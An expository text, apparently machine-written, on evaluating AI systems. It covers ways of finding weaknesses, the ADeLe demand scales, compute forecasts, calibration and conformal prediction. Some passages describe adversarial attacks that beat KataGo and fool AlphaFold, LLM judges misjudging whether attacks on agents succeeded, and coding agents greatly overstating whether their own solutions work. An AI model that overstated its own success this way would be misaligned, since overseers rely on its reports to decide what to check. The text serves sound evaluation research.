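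Researchers usually ask a language model to describe the weakness behind a group of failures. *TIDE* (2026) gives the language model tasks that the tested model failed and tasks that it passed, with reference answers, and asks which high-level capabilities the tested model lacks. The passed tasks help rule out wrong descriptions. If all the failed tasks are long word problems, for example, the weakness could appear to be long word problems, even though the tested model also passed many of those.

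A model asked for a weakness will nearly always name one, so its description is only a hypothesis. To test it, researchers can write new tasks that fit the description and see whether the model fails them more often than other tasks. Suppose the proposed weakness is counting overlapping objects. If the model fails 12 of 20 new tasks with overlapping objects but only 2 of 20 other counting tasks, the description helps users predict failures. If it fails 2 of 20 in both cases, the original group of failures was probably a coincidence. The description of the weakness with rings passed a demanding version of this test when Pelrine used it to win games by hand.

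Many weaknesses in current language models may persist. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the strongest models typically failed only one of four closely related questions, which suggests that their remaining failures do not fit neatly into categories people would recognise. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks by which models pass and fail them, without using descriptions at that stage. This grouping also helps predict one model's failures from other models' records.

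### How many of the failures are real

People also have to check that the failures are real. An automated search looks for tasks on which the model gets low marks, so it will tend to collect faulty tasks, which also produce low marks. In their physics audit, Ansari and colleagues traced most apparent errors to the questions, the answer keys or the marking, even though people had written the tests.

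Using another model to judge results can be just as misleading. Saban's study included 630 records of attacks on AI agents. A language model read some of these records and judged whether the attacks had succeeded, and Saban compared its verdicts with what happened when the actions were carried out. The two success rates differed by 73 to 100 percentage points.

A search result is most useful when something outside the models can determine whether an answer is correct, such as a game score, a test run of a program or a proof checker. Consistency checks help in some other cases. For open-ended work above human level, people can use a list of discovered weaknesses to decide where to look, but they should not treat an unchecked count of them as a failure rate.

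### Whether deliberately chosen inputs matter

The objection that nobody meets these inputs in ordinary use is largely true of KataGo. Its users wanted a strong opponent and good analysis, and they got both for years without seeing it lose to a ring attack, so average performance was the right measure for them.

The objection fails when somebody gains from the system's mistakes. A fraudster who discovers that a bank's system overlooks one kind of payment will send many of them, so how often such payments occurred in the past is a poor guide to how often they will occur in the future. The search also has to succeed only once. Wang and colleagues needed a lot of computing to find the weakness, but Pelrine could then exploit it without any.

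A group of people can end up searching for a system's mistakes without meaning any harm. If applicants who only want a loan keep rewording their applications until an automated system approves them, those who should have been refused will tend to settle on wordings that the system misjudges.

Even a cooperative partner can cause a failure by behaving in an unfamiliar way. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), researchers trained an agent for a game in which two agents move around without seeing each other's position. Paired with a copy of itself, the agent earned a reward of 240. The researchers then searched for partners that would do badly with it, excluding any that sabotaged the game. With one partner they found, the reward fell to 4.6 because the agent had learned to assume that both players would pass each other clockwise, and this partner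 didn't follow that convention. A person who had learned the game elsewhere might easily not follow it either.

### What an unsuccessful search is worth

If a search finds nothing, either the system has no weakness of the kind the search looked for or the search missed it. The result is more reassuring if the search was likely to find a weakness that existed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious weakness. If the search would find an existing weakness 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. If it would find one only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%.

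The Go studies contain several unsuccessful searches that would have misled anyone who relied on them:

- Wang and colleagues tried simple tricks such as copying the opponent's moves in mirror image or playing at random along the edge. None worked well once KataGo could no longer pass too early.
- Their successful adversary trained for 545 million steps. At about 220 million, it still won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.
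- In the nine-round experiment, three of the adversaries did rather badly against the versions they had trained to beat. The final adversary beat those versions too, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier searches had got stuck.
- Against the final defended version, one new adversary stopped improving with a win rate of 4% at 4,096 visits. Another, trained with more computing, won 42% of its games against the same version at 65,536 visits.

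Developers can estimate how good a search is by trying it on a system with a known weakness, such as the version from before a repair. If the search misses that weakness, its failure to find others is little evidence that there are none. If the search finds the weakness, developers know that it works for weaknesses of that kind, though perhaps not for others.

An unsuccessful search can also support a more limited claim about how much computing an attack would need. Tseng and colleagues propose to measure a system's robustness partly by how much computing it takes to train an adversary that beats it. A developer could then say that a particular method, using a tenth of the computing that went into training the system, found no reliable way to make it fail. This claim would be useful to someone worried about attackers with less computing than that, as long as nobody invents a more efficient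 method. For a language model, the developer would also have to say which model proposed the tasks, how many it proposed and who checked the answers.

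## Predicting success from what a task demands

A list of known weaknesses is little help in predicting how likely a system is to succeed at a new task that resembles none of them. A single scale of difficulty gives poor estimates, because a model may be able to handle the logic of a medical problem but lack the knowledge to solve it. Rating the task's demands for logic and knowledge separately might work better.

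In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rate the demands of each question on 18 scales and use the ratings to predict whether a model will answer it correctly. They call the method ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Lexin Zhou also led the 2024 study in which models failed at easy additions.

### How ADeLe describes a question

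Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, with one each for the natural sciences, the social sciences, formal sciences such as mathematics, applied sciences such as medicine and law, and everyday life.

The other two cover features that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to answer. Ten easy additions marked as a single question have a higher volume than one addition but need no more skill at arithmetic. A nineteenth number is the chance of getting the question wrong by guessing, which is 75% with four options.

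Each scale runs from 0 (not needed) to 5+, with a written description and three example questions for every level. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o use the descriptions to rate 16,108 questions of 63 kinds, taken from 20 benchmarks. For example, a question that tests whether the reader understands that a character in a story holds a false belief might get 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

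The ratings suggest that many benchmarks do not test the abilities they are named for. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculation, but its questions varied most usefully in how much attention was needed to find the relevant details.

### From results to an ability profile

Testers profile a model by having it answer all the questions, then calculating its success rate at each level of each scale. If a question needs a little logic and a lot of legal knowledge, a wrong answer is weak evidence of how well the model handles logic. Zhou and colleagues therefore count a question towards a scale only if none of its other demands is at a higher level.

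They then fit an ability-difficulty curve to the success rates. A model's ability is roughly the level on the scale at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences, based on 3,785 questions.

Llama answered 62% of these questions correctly. If the test had contained 500 copies of every level-5 question, Llama's score would have dropped below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3, because its success rate at each level would not have changed. An ability estimate depends much less than a benchmark score on how many hard questions the test-makers included.

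The 18 abilities form the model's ability profile. Across the 15 models Zhou and colleagues tested, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better at logic, quantitative reasoning and picking out relevant information.

Profiles can explain scores that seem to contradict each other. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although all four benchmarks supposedly test reasoning. The model's ability levels were 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logic and 4.2 for abstraction. A typical GSM8K question requires only levels 2, 1 and 0 of these abilities, respectively, while OlymMATH Hard requires about level 4 of all three. GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy but more scientific knowledge.

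The score of 13.3% is still surprisingly low, since a demand of 4 is below all three abilities. A likely reason is that several high demands compound. With curves of slope 1, the model would meet the three demands 62%, 57% and 55% of the time. If it had to meet all three and its failures were independent, it would succeed 20% of the time.

### One question from rating to prediction

The table shows the ratings that Zhou and colleagues give in their supplement for one example, a medical question about a 58-year-old man. The last column shows the chance that a hypothetical model with an ability of 4.3 on every scale would meet each demand, assuming the curve has slope 1.

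| Level | Scales on which the question has this level | Chance of meeting each demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Abstraction, other minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, social sciences | 99% |
| 1 | Verbal expression, knowing what one knows | 96% |
| 2 | Attention, finding relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, formal sciences, volume | 91% |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logic, atypicality | 79% |
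| 4 | Natural sciences | 57% |
| 5+ | Applied sciences | 33% |

The supplement includes a formula for combining these chances by hand. If p₁ to p₁₈ are the chances and g is the chance of guessing correctly, the estimate is

S = ( (p₁^r + … + p₁₈^r + g^r) / 19 )^(1/r)

This is a kind of average, and a smaller r gives the lowest chances more influence. Zhou and colleagues tried three values of r, and 0.25 was best at separating successes from failures. If nobody could guess the answer, g is 0 and S is 68%.

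On the same assumptions, another of their examples, with no demand above 2, gets an estimate of 78%. The model has only a one-in-three chance of meeting the demand for medical knowledge, yet the formula lowers the estimate by just ten points, because it averages this chance with 17 higher ones. When g is 0, the formula can't give any question more than 81%. The formula is better for ranking questions than for estimating the chance of success.

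For their main results, Zhou and colleagues used a separate predictor called a random forest, trained for each model on questions the model had already attempted. A random forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the training questions into groups by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the demand for applied sciences is above 3, and records how often the model succeeded in each group. For a new question, each tree gives the success rate of the group the question falls into, and the forest averages these rates. The forest uses the 19 numbers rather than the ability profile, so it can learn that one very high demand is enough to make a model fail.

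### How accurate the predictions are

The 15 models ranged from OpenAI's Babbage-002, which answered 10% of the questions correctly, to its reasoning model o1, which got 84% right. Zhou and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well each predictor separated successes from failures. AUROC is the chance that the predictor gave a higher estimate to a random question the model answered correctly than to a random question it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1.

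They tested the predictors on new questions of familiar kinds, on kinds of question they had left out of the training, and on whole benchmarks they had left out. The figures are averages that give more weight to the more accurate models:

| Information used | Familiar kinds | New kinds | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most informative numbers | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
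| Atypicality, volume and guessing | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The model's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A language model trained to predict success from a question's text scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, matching ADeLe, but only 0.79 on new kinds. It also took about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model whose success it predicted, compared with four seconds on a laptop chip for the random forest. A predictor based on the average meaning of the words scored 0.81 on familiar kinds and 0.74 on new ones. Both predictors lost much more accuracy than ADeLe on new benchmarks.

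GPT-4o produced the single rating by judging how difficult a question seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. ADeLe's lead over this rating shrinks from 0.11 on familiar kinds of question to 0.05 on new benchmarks. On the new benchmarks, the rating alone therefore achieves about four fifths of ADeLe's improvement over a coin toss.

ADeLe's predicted chances of success are accurate on average. They differed from the actual success rates by about one percentage point on familiar kinds of question and four on new benchmarks. That is accurate enough to estimate a model's score on a batch of questions or to choose between models.

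Finding the individual failures is harder, even on familiar kinds of question. The predictor gave o1 less than a 50% chance of success on 1,296 of the 16,108 questions. Since o1 failed about 2,500, at least 1,200 of its failures were on questions with an estimate of 50% or more. A person who redid only the questions with estimates below 50% would miss all of these failures.

The predictor also can't distinguish between questions with the same ratings. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that two similar wordings of a question would normally get the same ratings, even if a model answers only one correctly. This seriously limits the predictor's usefulness for the strongest current models, whose failures on *Humanity's First Exam* often did not extend to similar questions.

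Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes ADeLe's predictions for specific new tasks as accurate. A score of 0.75 is clearly better than chance, but it means that when a question the model gets right is paired with one it gets wrong, the one it gets wrong has the higher estimated chance of success in one pair out of four.

### What the levels mean, and what lies above them

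Zhou and colleagues define the levels by how many people can answer a question, with each level making those people ten times rarer. A question is at level l if l is the lowest number for which at least 95% of random groups of 10^l people would include someone who answers correctly. (The paper has "highest", evidently a slip.) By the rule of three, this requires that about 3 in every 10^l people can answer. At level 3, between 3 and 30 people in 1,000 can do so, and at level 5, between 3 and 30 in 100,000.

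The researchers thought of the knowledge levels as roughly elementary, middle and high school, undergraduate and graduate education, compared these stages with statistics on how many people reach each one, and extended the same rule of thumb to the other scales. They did not give the questions to 100,000 people, and they leave a proper calibration to future work.

How few people can answer a question is also an odd measure of its difficulty for a language model. GPT-4o and the human raters both gave the top level for applied sciences to a question about treating back pain in a patient with a history of cancer, and GPT-4o answered it correctly. Few members of the public could answer it, mainly because few have studied osteopathy. Someone who has might find it routine, and a language model has been trained on the textbooks. So a high level on the knowledge scales may reflect how few people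 study a subject more than how hard the question is.

The top level, 5+, includes everything that fewer than about 30 people in 100,000 can do. A hard graduate exam question and an unsolved problem in mathematics could both get this rating, so the scale does not distinguish between the tasks that matter most for a system above human level.

Zhou and colleagues describe the scales as having no upper end and expect to add higher levels as models improve. But level 9 already refers to groups of a billion people, and level 10 refers to groups of ten billion, which is more than the world's population. A problem that nobody can solve has no level at all. Researchers could define higher levels another way, such as by the number of reasoning steps, but these would no longer be on the human scale, and steps of reasoning would not be comparable with levels of knowledge.

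The ability estimates have the same problem. The best models' success rates were still well above 0% at level 5, so the data did not show where their curves would reach zero. Zhou and colleagues assumed that success falls to zero at level 20 and gave this assumption half the total weight when fitting each curve. Some of the published abilities are therefore above 5, although no questions were that demanding.

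For a model that rarely fails, the prediction depends mostly on this assumption. Suppose a model gets 98% of questions right at every level from 1 to 5. A curve with slope 1 fits all five results to within about two percentage points whether the ability is set at 9 or 15. In both cases, it predicts almost no success at level 20. From these results we can tell that the model's ability is well above 5, but not where it starts to fail.

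### Whether an AI can rate the demands

People would need years to rate every question on every scale, so the method relies on GPT-4o to do the rating. For comparison, five people rated a sample of 900 questions, with three people rating each question, and settled their larger disagreements in discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would produce. With six levels, this corresponds to a typical difference of about one level, or a factor of ten in the number of people who could answer the question.

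All five raters were authors of the paper, so the comparison doesn't show that outsiders would read the descriptions the same way. They also reported that some questions were beyond their expertise. Every rater would have this problem with tasks above human level, so agreement between people and an AI would be weak evidence that either was right.

Some of the differences were large. The human raters gave a question about the results of fertilisation a 0 for applied sciences, presumably because they counted it as biology, while GPT-4o gave it a 4. GPT-4o's rating was higher in all the large disagreements that Zhou and colleagues list.

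GPT-4o rated how demanding the questions were, and it was also the most predictable of the 15 models whose success the researchers predicted. It was still the most predictable when DeepSeek-V3 did the rating, which counts against the explanation that GPT-4o rated questions as demanding when it found them hard itself. DeepSeek-V3's ratings were about as useful overall as GPT-4o's, while those of a much smaller Llama model agreed less with people and gave worse predictions. The quality of the rater therefore matters, and a rater that can't solve a problem may not recognise what solving it would take.

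AI also helped decide which questions stayed in the test. Zhou and colleagues started with 21,996 questions and removed more than a quarter, mainly because GPT-4o judged them faulty or unclear or because two AI markers did not clearly agree on GPT-4o's answer. The filtering was sensible, since faulty questions would have distorted the results, but users often ask unclear questions, and the predictor may do worse on them.

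### Predicting failures from other models

Researchers can avoid rating demands by using other models' results. Saban does this in FailureScope, which groups tasks mainly by which models pass and fail them, so a group often contains more than one subject. Some general-knowledge questions were grouped with programming tasks because the same models failed both.

Saban collected results for 18 models on 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks and kept the 1,253 tasks on which at least one of four newer models had failed. To test the method, Saban left out one model at a time, formed the groups from the other 17, and predicted the groups in which the omitted model would fail more than half the tasks. Copying the record of the most similar model gave an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the other models.

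The figure of 0.88 is not comparable with ADeLe's 0.84, because Saban predicted failure on groups of tasks, while Zhou and colleagues predicted it on single questions. Averaging over a group removes much of the variation that makes failures on single questions hard to predict.

The results also depended on how complete the records were. Twelve of the models had no results on three of the six benchmarks, and Saban filled the gaps with each model's average. A version of the method using the five most similar models scored at least 0.947 for each of the six models with full records, but only 0.51, about chance level, for Yi-34B.

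The high scores for the newer models may partly reflect the choice of tasks. The leading models all failed the same 836 of the 1,253 tasks, which makes their failures easy to predict from one another. That number is suspiciously high, since one of the six benchmarks was GSM8K, on which the small DeepSeek model in the ADeLe study scored 90.5%. Some of the shared failures may come from how the answers were marked.

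FailureScope may be most useful for deciding what to test. Saban compared ways of choosing 50 tasks to find out which groups a new model handles worst. Choosing some from every group gave a ranking that correlated at 0.81 with the ranking from all the tasks, compared with 0.34 for a random choice. With 500 tasks, several other methods did at least as well. A firm that can run only a small test of a new model could therefore learn more by choosing tasks from all the known groups.

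### Predicting scores from training compute

Developers sometimes want to forecast a model's performance before it exists. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the benchmark score a model can reach from the amount of computing in its pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. The paper uses results on six benchmarks for about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026.

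Models with the same pre-training can score very differently, because developers train them further in different ways. Zhang and colleagues therefore ignored the average and estimated a boundary that 98% of models with a given amount of computing stay below. If z is the logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations, the boundary is

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

where y₀ is the lowest value of the curve, y₀ + L is its ceiling, and a and β set its position and steepness. For 10²⁴ operations, the boundary was 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on GPQA.

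Zhang and colleagues tested the boundaries by fitting them to the models of one period and measuring what share of the next period's models scored above them. That share should be 2%, and on four of the six benchmarks it was within two percentage points of that. On mathematics, the boundary kept rising, so too many of the newer models scored above the fitted one. The same happened to a lesser extent on following instructions.

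Knowing the amount of computing reduced the average error in the share of models below the boundary only modestly, from 3.6 percentage points with a flat line that ignored computing to 2.2 with the curve. The method predicts only total scores, so even a perfect forecast of 54% in mathematics would not show which problems the model will get wrong.

### New kinds of model and task

Zhou and colleagues held out whole benchmarks to test ADeLe on material that was new to the predictor. But all their benchmarks were written questions with a definite answer that an AI could mark, and most came from 2024 conference papers. They did not include images, robotics or tasks with long or varied answers. The score of 0.75 is therefore no evidence that ADeLe can predict success on a week-long programming project or a research plan.

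Even within this range, the predictions were least dependable for reasoning models, the newest kind. In their 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues report that moving to new benchmarks lowered the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by only 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. They say this is probably because the training questions covered too few combinations of demands and too few were hard enough to make the best models fail. More varied questions would help with the first problem, but the second will get worse as models improve, because a predictor can learn where a model fails only from its failures.

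ADeLe can forecast a new model's performance only after the model has answered its questions. A single predictor trained on all 15 models did no better than separate ones, and the most informative scales differed between families of models. Testing each new model takes longer than relying on results from older ones, but it avoids assuming that the new model will fail in the same ways. Zhou and colleagues prepared a shorter test of 6,179 questions that gives nearly the same profiles.

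FailureScope does rely on that assumption. Saban cites earlier work in which predictions based on similar models got worse for models stronger than those already measured, and accepts this as a limitation. Saban's collection of 363 conversation tasks shows why this happens. All five models failed all 162 tasks in the largest group. A better model will presumably solve some of them, but the record is the same for all 162, so it can't be used to predict which. A new task has no record until other models have tried it.

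Zhang and colleagues avoided extrapolation in their main tests by comparing later models with the boundary only where the amounts of computing overlapped. The tests therefore show that most boundaries lasted from one period to the next, but not that they hold for models with more computing than any before. They also warn that a new training method could raise the boundary for the same amount of computing. Their method would detect this only after new models had exceeded the old boundary.

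The predicted boundary was too low on mathematics, and so were the estimates from transcripts of saturated tests when the first reasoning models appeared. Underestimates like these are dangerous only for a developer who uses the forecast as an upper bound on what the model can do, because someone who wants to rely on the model finds that it does better than expected.

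## Confidence reported by the system itself

ADeLe and similar methods predict a system's failures from the outside. A user could instead ask the system how confident it is in each answer. If it reported low confidence whenever it was likely to be wrong, people would know which answers to recheck, even on tasks they could not do themselves.

### Calibration, and telling right answers from wrong ones

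A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To find out, testers group its answers by stated confidence and mark them. In this invented example, two systems give the same 1,000 answers but state different levels of confidence:

| Confidence stated by A | Confidence stated by B | Answers | Correct | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 200 | 100 | 50% |
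| 70% | 90% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 90% | 99% | 500 | 450 | 90% |

A is perfectly calibrated. B is overconfident by 30, 20 and 9 percentage points. B's average gap, weighted by the number of answers, is 16.5 points. Researchers call this weighted average the expected calibration error.

Yet B's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as A's does. Both have an AUROC of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. With either system, a user who rechecked the 500 answers in the first two rows would catch 190 of the 240 mistakes.

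A third system could state 76%, its overall accuracy, for every answer. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence would not help anyone find its mistakes. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than this, because anyone with the table can read B's "80%" as 50%.

### AlphaFold's confidence scores

The strongest case for trusting a system's own confidence comes from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts this shape from the sequence of residues far more accurately than earlier programs did. Nobody can tell by looking at a prediction whether it is right, but laboratories can determine the real structure by experiment.

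AlphaFold gives each residue a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates another score, the lDDT. Researchers can calculate the lDDT only when they have the experimental structure. They measure the distances between nearby atoms in that structure and find what share of those distances the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The lDDT is the average of the four shares. If they are 50%, 70%, 90% and 98%, the lDDT is 77. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that a separate part of AlphaFold's network learns during training to predict the lDDT, and its prediction for a new protein is the pLDDT.

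*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) compared pLDDT with the real score, lDDT, for 10,215 protein chains whose structures came out after AlphaFold's training data ended. The correlation was 0.73, and the best-fitting line was lDDT = 0.967 × pLDDT + 1.9. On average, pLDDT was almost perfectly calibrated, since a pLDDT of 90 corresponds to a real score of about 89, and a pLDDT of 70 to about 70.

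Those researchers worked at DeepMind, but outsiders also found the scores informative. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, measured how far residues were from their positions in experimental structures:

| pLDDT | Median error | More than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
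| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

Two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals typically differ by 0.3 Å, but one in ten of the residues with the highest pLDDT confidence scores is more than 2 Å off. This happens partly because pLDDT describes only a residue's neighbourhood. If a section of the protein has the right shape but sits at the wrong angle to the rest, its residues will still score highly.

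AlphaFold gives each residue a confidence score out of 100, called pLDDT, so a biologist can see which parts of a prediction to rely on before doing any experiment. In human proteins, 36% of residues score above 90 and 58% above 70. Many proteins have stretches with no fixed shape, so a low score does not always indicate a mistake. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found that low pLDDT identifies these stretches about as well as the best specialised programs.

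### Where AlphaFold's confidence misleads

Some proteins switch between two folds. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested AlphaFold on 92 of these proteins. Most or all of them were probably in its training data. In more than 280,000 predictions, using several versions and methods, AlphaFold found both folds for only 32 proteins. It found the alternative fold for just one of seven other fold-switching proteins outside its training data.

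Choosing the most confident predictions made the results worse. With the most successful method, 30% of all predicted structures matched neither of the protein's two folds, but among the highest-ranked structures the share was nearly 70%. According to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, newer programs also tend to predict a single dominant shape.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested AlphaFold 3, which also predicts where a small molecule, such as a drug, attaches to a protein. They took 285 known pairs of protein and molecule and destroyed the attachment site in the input by replacing all its residues. One version used glycine, which removes the side chains that hold the molecule. Another used phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket. A third used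 residues with properties unlike the originals.

Among pairs with a confidence score above 80, AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule within 2 Å of its real position in 78% of the unaltered cases. It still placed the molecule there in 42–52% of cases after the changes, which had left no suitable site.

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) altered 200 whole proteins, replacing residues with ones that should disrupt the fold as much as possible. With 20% of the residues replaced, AlphaFold 3's average overall confidence was 0.62, still above the usual threshold of 0.6 for high confidence. Neither group made the altered proteins in a laboratory, and a few may keep their shape, but it is very unlikely that most do.

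AlphaFold 3 was also more confident when its training data contained a similar structure (a correlation of 0.39). This is reasonable for natural proteins, because a program should be more accurate on familiar structures. It is misleading when someone has changed a protein so much that it no longer has the familiar structure. AlphaFold's confidence is therefore dependable for natural proteins with one stable fold, but a high score does not show that a protein is one of these.

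### Whether language models can predict their own failures

A language model can also estimate its chance of success before it starts. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained early Anthropic models to do this. For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers, so a question with 20 right answers had a true chance of two thirds. On new trivia questions, the largest model's estimates were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. Results on other kinds of task depended on the training:

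| Task | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on four kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The four kinds were trivia and every task in the table except the word problems. Calibration carried over less well than AUROC. After training on trivia alone, the estimates distinguished very well between arithmetic problems the model could and could not solve, but their Brier score was 0.19, compared with 0.04 after the broader training.

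A model's confidence estimates may reflect only how hard a question is for models in general. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different training data on questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's confidence was only about six percentage points higher on the questions it answered correctly than on those the other model did.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked newer models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. They switched off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could do from those they could not. More capable models were not generally better at making this distinction, although Claude models improved as they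 became more capable.

Success is harder to predict on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 software tasks that typically required changes to several files. A separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success before and after the attempt. Before the attempt, it could read the task and the existing code but not run anything. Afterwards, it could also read the proposed solution.

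| Model | Actual success | Predicted success after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Reading the solution did not make Claude's estimates more accurate, perhaps because a plausible-looking solution is reassuring. With only 100 tasks, the test could not show whether reading it made them less accurate. Estimates during the attempt were no better. Claude's average confidence was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones. In a similar test by Barkan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

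Telling the agent to look for bugs made it less overconfident. But GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell equally for good and bad solutions, so the instruction did not help distinguish them. A simple statistical correction of that model's original estimates gave much better calibration. The other two models' confidence fell more for bad solutions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

All three models are now well behind the best, but the problem persists. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before taking any action. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. Models can be better calibrated on other tests. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 7 points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, though a human tester had a smaller gap.

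Even when a system's confidence has a good AUROC, it may be a poor guide to whether a particular attempt will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two small agents on simulated household tasks. Early in an attempt, their confidence separated easy tasks from hard ones well, with an AUROC of about 0.83 for both agents. It was much worse at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task, with AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.46. Such confidence could help a user decide which tasks to give an agent, but not which results to accept.

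### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can turn even poor confidence scores into a guarantee. The system gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and the user chooses how often the set must contain the right answer. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version. With 100 held-out cases and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

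1. Collect 100 cases with known answers that the system did not see in training.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the right answer, so that a high score means the system was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of cases and α the error rate the user will accept. Here 101 × 0.9 is 90.9, so the threshold is the 91st smallest score.
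4. For a new case, include every answer whose score would not exceed the threshold.

Suppose the 91st smallest score is 0.85. The set then includes every answer with a probability of at least 15%. If a diagnostic system gives pneumonia 62%, bronchitis 25%, asthma 9% and heart failure 4%, the set is pneumonia and bronchitis.

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 100, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places when all the scores are sorted. The set contains the right answer if that score is among the lowest 91, and the chance of that is 91/101, or 90.1%. In general, if no scores are tied, the chance is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

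This is an average over all the sets of 100 cases that testers might have collected. For a single set, the long-run figure has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so it could easily be 87% or 93%. With 1,000 cases, it is typically between 88% and 92%.

The guarantee holds even if the system's probabilities are meaningless, but the sets are then too long to be useful. Like the rule of three, the guarantee covers only the average, so it still holds if the sets always contain the right answer for 90% of patients and never for the other 10%. Testers can calculate a separate threshold for each group, but only for groups they have thought of and have held-out cases from. No method can guarantee 90% for every kind of case without further assumptions.

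The most important assumption is that new cases resemble the held-out ones. Suppose half of the held-out scans are of infants and half of adults, and the sets contain the right diagnosis for 98% of infants and 82% of adults, which averages 90%. In a hospital where only 5% of scans are of infants, the average falls to 0.05 × 98% + 0.95 × 82%, or 82.8%. Testers who know how the mix has changed can correct for this by giving more weight to the adult cases, but only if the relation between scan and diagnosis has stayed the same.

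### Declining to answer

A system can also decline to answer when its confidence is low. For system A in the first table, the choices are:

| Minimum confidence | Answers given | Wrong | Error rate | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 240 | 24% | 0 |
| 70% | 800 | 140 | 17.5% | 100 |
| 90% | 500 | 50 | 10% | 310 |

To reach the lowest error rate, the system withholds 310 right answers. An error rate therefore means little without knowing how many questions the system declined, since a system that declines everything makes no mistakes. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, declining half the questions would leave the error rate at 24%.

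The best minimum confidence for answering depends on the cost of a mistake. If a right answer earns $1 and a wrong one loses $3, answering is profitable on average only when the chance of being right is above 75%. A would answer the 500 questions in its top group and earn $450 − $150 = $300. B states at least 80% for everything, so it would answer all 1,000 and earn $760 − $720 = $40. Calibration matters here, even though both systems rank their answers equally well.

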